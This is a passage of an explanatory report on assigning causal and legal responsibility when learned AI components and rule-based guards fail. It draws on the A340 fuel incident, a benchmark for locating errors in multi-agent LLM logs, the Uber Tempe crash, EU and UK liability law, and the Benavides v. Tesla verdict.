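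The causal measures and the contracts give different results because a cause is anything that made a difference, whereas a breach requires a duty. Engineers should use causal shares to find which changes would have prevented the failure and how much each would have helped. They should use contracts to decide who has to repair what and whether the safety case still holds, though courts have their own rules for dividing damages. If the company looked only at the Shapley shares, it might retrain the network and leave the guard as it was, and the next driving error would cause another crash. If it looked only at the contracts, it could overlook a driver that fails every hour and relies on the guard each time.

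Sometimes a component fails because its assumptions were false. If snow caused the distance error and the perception contract covered only dry weather, the perception software did not violate it. The investigator then has to find out who was supposed to keep the car off snowy roads. If nobody was, the designers didn't make anyone responsible for ensuring that the assumption held.

### When the protections work as specified

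If every component met its contract and the system still failed, the division of duties was wrong. The A340 fuel emergency of February 2005, described earlier, was nearly such a case. It began when an ordinary fault kept the active fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. The aircraft had a second fuel computer and a separate low-fuel sensor for such cases, but neither helped.

*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, published by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch in 2007, describes how the two computers decided which was in charge. Each rated its own health from 0 (best) to 7, and the healthier one took control. A false report of a faulty temperature sensor could worsen a computer's rating to 5. In a bench test, engineers set one computer to level 5 and disabled all the control outputs of the other, which was in charge. The disabled computer stayed in charge because its rating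 was still better. The investigators concluded that this may have happened in flight.

The warning computer also followed its specification, which required it to ignore the separate low-fuel sensor unless both fuel computers had failed. When the investigators simulated a low-fuel signal while both computers appeared to be working, no warning came on, as they expected. Airbus UK had designed the fuel system and Airbus France the warning system. The two offices coordinated through specification documents and meetings, and detailed information about each system stayed within the office that designed it.

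One component did break its contract. A programming error had removed an integrity checker's ability to shut off a fuel computer's outputs when it detected a discrepancy, which prevented a handover that should have been possible. Correcting that error would not have changed the health ratings or the warning rule. The components' contracts, taken together, did not ensure the required warning to the crew before an engine runs out of fuel.

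Littlewood and Rushby place the main flaw in the requirements. A guard that checked each component against its own specification would have found little wrong on this flight, so they would instead monitor a property of the whole system, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. An alarm based on that distribution could have gone off much earlier. The AAIB recommended changing the warning rule so that the separate sensor can always trigger a low-fuel warning.

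### How well people and models find the cause

In the car example, the investigator knows what would have happened after each correction. In practice, investigators usually have to infer this from a log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard this is when the failure occurs in a team of language-model agents that share a task, such as answering a question by searching the web. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 such systems. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure by choosing the earliest decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

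The experts needed 84 hours, almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and had to discuss those cases until they agreed. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table averages the results across automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
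|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent responsible for a failure, but it found the step where the error occurred less often than guessing would have. Identifying the agent is easier partly because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a prediction can name the wrong step and still name the right agent. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and accuracy in finding the step was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o placed the error within five steps of the right one 43% of the time when it read the whole log, which could still save a person some reading.

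The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing single ones. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, which is enough for developers to know where to start.

The 14.2% describes the methods of early 2025, and GPT-4o is now an old model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model of that time, beat GPT-4o in three of four comparisons on the hand-built system but found the right step in at most 14% of cases. DeepSeek's R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of the four. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), a small specialized system that generates no text, has since beaten the methods based on language models at finding the step, and it takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) reports that long logs were still a problem in September 2026, and newer benchmarks such as LongRCA Bench (cited in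 *RecordRoute*, 2026) focus on them.

Finding the component that caused a failure is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what to look for. Suppose a search agent reads "Saturday" as "Friday", a checking agent approves the result, and a payment agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The Who&When benchmark would label the search agent's misreading, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, labels the earliest step after which every continuation fails. Here that would be the purchase, although the payment agent only did as instructed. Another benchmark, TRAIL, labels all the errors in a log. A method that correctly identifies what happened can therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

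The choice of rule matters even more for guarded systems, because the learned part acts first and the guard responds. A rule that picks the earliest decisive error will therefore pick the learned part whenever correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. In the car crash, it would not pick the guard. The rule from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* picks the moment when the car passed the 35-metre mark without braking, which is when the guard should have acted. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the earliest error is a convention of the benchmark. Developers who use these tools on a guarded system should ask for every decisive error.

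### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved a learned perception system, two possible guards and a human operator. The table is based on the NTSB's crash report.

| Component | What it did |
|---|---|
| Perception | Detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification and never recognized her as a pedestrian. |
| Path prediction | Discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed, and never correctly predicted her path. |
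| Planning | Determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. |
| Uber's emergency braking | Did not act, because the design ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash. |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Were switched off while Uber's system was driving. |
| Operator | Looked down towards her phone from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. Began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. |

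The car slowed from 45 mph to 39 mph before it hit the pedestrian, but only because it was preparing for a right turn. According to *Blind Spot*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, the system still treated her as a stationary obstacle 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to swerve around her. It dropped the plan moments later when the lidar data showed a moving bicycle.

According to an estimate Uber gave the NTSB, Uber's revised software would have recognized the pedestrian and started to brake more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If either correction alone would have prevented the crash, the software and the operator each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. If Volvo's braking system would also have prevented it, switching that system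 off has a degree of 1 too, and each of the three has a share of 1/3. The NTSB didn't determine whether Volvo's system would have prevented the crash. It found only that switching the system off removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

The ban on emergency braking made the crash more severe. Suppose the car had braked fully when the system recognized the danger, at about 40 mph and 1.2 seconds before impact. With the brakes from the earlier example, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 25 mph instead of 39. The ban was therefore not a but-for cause of the collision, but it may have been a but-for cause of her death.

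The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter *automation complacency* (people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works) as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The causal measures don't justify ranking the operator ahead of the software, but the contracts do. Uber's software was still in development and everyone expected it to fail at times, so its contract guaranteed little. The operator, however, violated company procedures that explicitly required watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

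The contracts also show a poor division of duties. Uber had assigned a person to act as the guard and switched off the automatic one. Less than five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could have checked recordings of the operators' behaviour but rarely did. An investigator who considered only the operator's breach would recommend a more careful operator. After the crash, Uber changed the division of duties by bringing back the second operator, monitoring operators' attention in real time and keeping Volvo's safety systems available.

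### The logs and replay tests an investigator needs

The A340 investigators had trouble establishing what happened, partly because the records were incomplete. The flight recorder stored fuel quantities only once every 64 seconds. It showed no fault in the second fuel computer, although the crew had seen a warning about that computer shortly after takeoff. Another recorder had no space left. The aircraft's printed fault summary listed only the first occurrence of each fault. The computers later passed all their tests, and the original failure did not recur in 38 flights on a test aircraft.

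Developers of a guarded system can avoid most of these gaps by deciding in advance what to record:

| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with synchronized clocks | Work out what the perception software should have reported |
| The learned part's output before the guard changes it | Separate the learned part's errors from the guard's |
| The guard's inputs, settings and decisions | Tell a wrong distance from a wrong threshold |
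| Commands as they arrive at the brakes or tools, and the response | Detect correct commands that never arrived, as on the A340 |
| Versions of the model, software, settings and contracts | Rebuild the system as it was |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Repeat a language model's run as closely as possible |
| What human operators saw and did | Check whether they could have intervened |

With these records, the investigator can run the tests in this order:

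1. Replay the failure unchanged. If it doesn't recur, the log is missing something or the system behaves randomly.
2. Give each component its recorded inputs and compare the output with its contract. If the inputs violated the component's assumptions, repeat the test with correct inputs.
3. Correct one error at a time and let the rest of the system respond. This is the but-for test.
4. Correct the errors in every combination, and calculate degrees of responsibility or Shapley shares from the results. Three errors have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, so the investigator may need to leave out the least plausible ones.

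The last two tests need a simulator as well as a recording. Once the car brakes earlier, the recorded camera images no longer match its position, and other drivers might have reacted differently. The results therefore depend on the simulator's accuracy. Corrections can also interact. If engineers had raised a guard's threshold to compensate for exaggerated distances, correcting only the distances would cause false alarms.

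Random behaviour limits how well we can identify the cause of a particular failure, and better records only partly remove that limit. Suppose a booking agent fails a task, then completes it in 40% of reruns, and in 90% of reruns after someone corrects one step. The correction helps on average, but the reruns cannot establish whether it would have prevented that particular failure, because different causal models can fit the same probabilities and still imply different outcomes in a single case (Triantafyllou et al., 2022).

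When evidence is missing, the investigator has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent should never receive more blame under uncertainty than it would with full information. They name the principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A contract that applies this principle to companies would reward a supplier whose component kept no logs, so it should also require each supplier to keep them.

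## Dividing liability among developers, suppliers and operators

A neural network can have a Shapley share of 2/3 in a crash, but it owns nothing and cannot pay damages. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" with liability of their own. People would still have had to supply the money for damages, and the Commission never proposed the change.

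The people and companies that develop, supply or operate a component are therefore responsible for what it is assigned to do. The table applies this to the crash in the previous section, in which the learned driver didn't brake and two errors delayed the guard.

| Role | Answers for | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a learned part | Training, testing and an honest account of its limits | The distance that was 10 metres too long |
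| Author of the guard | Whether the guard meets its specification | The wrong braking rate |
| Whoever chose the specification | Whether meeting it makes the car safe | Any hazard that the braking rule leaves out |
| Integrator | Whether the components' contracts fit together | An assumption of dry roads that nobody had to enforce |
| Operator | Where and how people use the system | Sending the car out in snow |

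### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer or the operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But if a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, neither may be able to predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

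However, developers can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. A company that puts a driving network on the road knows the network will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and can be held responsible for deciding to use it anyway. Adding a guard narrows the responsibility gap further, because the guard's author can predict when it will brake.

The law can also make someone pay without finding anyone blameworthy. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But compensation is only part of responsibility, as Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci explain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguish culpability, the duty to explain one's actions, the accountability of public bodies, and the duty to prevent harm. For example, a family may receive a large payment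 without ever learning why the network missed their daughter.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

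The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description in part. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation, although Uber had made her the car's only safeguard.

Sometimes the operator deserves much of the blame, as the Uber operator did for not watching the road. Blame should depend on whether the person had the information, time and authority to act. Someone who gets one second's warning lacks the control that would justify it.

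In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) propose a rule for assigning responsibility when an AI can refer uncertain cases to a person. If the AI refers a case and the person decides wrongly, the person is responsible. If the AI decides wrongly without referring the case, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake. The paper's justification is that an AI should always consider asking for help. For liability, the AI's share would have to pass to its developer.

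The rule gives designers a reason to refer more cases, but it can also create a moral crumple zone because it holds the reviewer responsible for errors in referred cases that Qi and colleagues define as beyond human ability. A company could then refer every hard case to an employee and let that employee take the blame.

### A learned component from one firm and a guard from another

Suppose one company supplies a car's learned driver, a second supplies the guard, and a carmaker combines them. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers all three. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs in the car or online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a carmaker that builds such software into a car is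 still liable for the car.

An injured person can claim from the carmaker if the car was defective, and also from a supplier whose defective component caused the defect. Each liable company owes the victim the full amount, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be almost impossible with a neural network, so the directive helps in several ways:

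- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

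The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence.

When a product exists to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. A guard's supplier can therefore be liable even if its code met the specification. But a component supplier isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions. The guard's supplier would have a defence if the carmaker had told it to assume a braking rate of 10 m/s², but not if it had misread the data sheet.

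The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. If a booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, the customer has to rely on contract and consumer law, and the airline has to rely on its contract with the model's developer.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Under the usual rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A supplier that only sells a sound component for someone else's design is usually not liable.

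### Duties along the supply chain under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Most fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. For high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

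A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants takes on the provider's duties, even if it did not train the model. Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with their component suppliers that specify what information and technical access the suppliers will give them.

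Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

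The Act regulates this report's two main examples less closely. It leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle legislation. An ordinary booking agent is not high-risk, although customers must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. But a breach of the Act's safety requirements can help a victim prove that a product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

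### The authorised company in the UK

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires one company to take responsibility for how a car drives before the car can legally drive itself. This company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is usually the manufacturer or software developer, and must show that it has the competence and money for the role. It can face fines or lose its authorisation if the car drives badly, and its managers can face prosecution if they conceal safety information. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must take over when the car gives a proper warning.

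A 2018 law covers compensation separately. The insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't need to know whether the guard or the network failed. Suppliers still have to settle that question with the authorised company, but the public can hold one company to account.

The government has aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The system covers only cars that meet the legal test for self-driving. If a car needs its driver to keep watching the road, the driver remains responsible for driving it, as in the case that led to the best-known American verdict.

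### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Autopilot steered and limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

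The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against both the driver, McGee, and Tesla. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and he admitted that watching the road was his job. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV but neither sounded a warning nor applied the emergency brakes. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on this road. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often restarted it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access.

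Tesla argued that the emergency braking was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, so its failure to react was not a defect. In this report's terms, that would make the crash a specification leak. The plaintiffs' expert could not determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or whether they had failed on their own. Judge Beth Bloom still let the case go to trial, because an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and misrepresentation. She allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in the touchscreen manual, according to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

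In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The table combines figures from Hanson Bridgett (2025), Tesla (2025) and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

| Damages | Total | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
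| Sum | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The percentages are the jury's view of fault, not causal shares like those in the previous section.

The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. The punitive damages may reflect other evidence, including Autopilot's earlier crashes, Tesla's exaggerated claims about it, and suggestions at trial that the company had deleted crash data.

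Tesla argued to Bloom that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing a company when the jury blamed mainly the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court won't overturn the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal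 as pending.

The outcome depended partly on who sued. According to Marquette's post, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing. Under the new EU directive, a driver's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective car owes to a bystander, so Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts usually award much smaller sums.

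### Control, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm

Lawmakers could assign liability to whoever controlled the system, whoever knew of the danger, or whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. In the Florida case, both parties meet each test. McGee controlled the accelerator, while Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work. McGee knew that he wasn't looking at the road, and Tesla had records of his 23 lockouts. He could have prevented this crash by looking up. Tesla could have prevented many crashes like it with a software restriction, though it disputes that this would have stopped McGee.

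The third test is the best guide to incentives, because liability is partly meant to prevent the next accident. The fleet in the failure-rate calculation has about three missed failures a year from causes that the learned driver and the guard share. At $10 million each, they cost $30 million a year, so cutting them tenfold would save $27 million. If the perception supplier could do this for $5 million a year, but its contract limited its liability to $1 million a year, it would lose money by making the improvement. The carmaker could pay for the work instead, but only if it knew about the problem, and the supplier may be the only one with the data.

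Knowledge is a poor test on its own, since a company could reduce its liability by staying ignorant. The law can avoid this by holding the company responsible for what it should have known, and by requiring it to test its system and keep records. Formal control is also insufficient, because a company can give a person a brake pedal and an instruction to pay attention without making it likely that they will react in time.

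Liability can also discourage safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for including some safety technology but not more. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms and possibly rear-end collisions. That concern is reasonable, and a court should weigh the harm from false alarms when it judges a missing safeguard. But the concern applies less to the other two safeguards. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted where drivers could use it.

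### Is a readable guard easier to blame?

If a guard's file contains the wrong braking rate, a lawyer can show a jury that number next to the correct value from the data sheet. A neural network has no comparable line, so the guard's author may be easier to blame than the network's developer, even when the network's error was larger. This could tempt companies to leave out guards or replace them with learned ones that nobody can read.

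Several things reduce the temptation to leave out a readable guard. The guard makes a defence easier, because its author can rerun it to show that it met its specification. The EU's presumptions help victims most where the technology is hardest to understand, which shifts some of the risk back to the opaque part. Leaving out the guard is also risky if a court considers the guard a reasonable alternative design, as the Florida plaintiffs argued about the missing safeguards.

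The problem is greatest when different companies supply the two parts. In the Florida case, it mattered less whether Autopilot or the emergency braking had failed, because Tesla was responsible for both. With two suppliers, each could have blamed the other, and the plaintiffs might have been unable to prove a case against either. This is a good reason to make one company liable to the victim, as the UK does, and let the suppliers divide the cost by contract.

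### What an integration agreement should fix

The companies should agree on that division before the system enters service, while none of them knows whose component will fail.

| Subject | What the agreement should say |
|---|---|
| Component contracts | The assumptions and guarantees of each version, and who must ensure that each assumption holds |
| Specification | Who approves it, and who pays if every component meets it and the system still causes harm |
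| Updates | How much notice a supplier gives before retraining a model, which tests to repeat, and who can restore the old version |
| Human supervision | What the operator must watch, how much warning they get, and who checks that they can respond in time |
| Stopping the system | Who can take the fleet out of service, and which warning signs oblige them to do so |
| Records | Who keeps which logs, for how long, and who can read them after a failure |
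| Investigation | Who runs the replay tests, where one component ends and the next begins, and how to calculate shares |
| Money | Who compensates victims first, who reimburses them, and how much insurance each company carries |

The entry on records needs a penalty for losing them. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the Florida judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If a supplier loses logs it had to keep, an agreement can require investigators to assume that the supplier's component failed.

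If a contract caps a supplier's liability below the cost of preventing a failure, the supplier has no financial reason to prevent it, as in the perception example. But a small supplier cannot pay $200 million even if its contract requires it to, so the carmaker may need to insure the risk and inspect the supplier's work itself. The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software company, but such an agreement cannot reduce what the company owes the victim.
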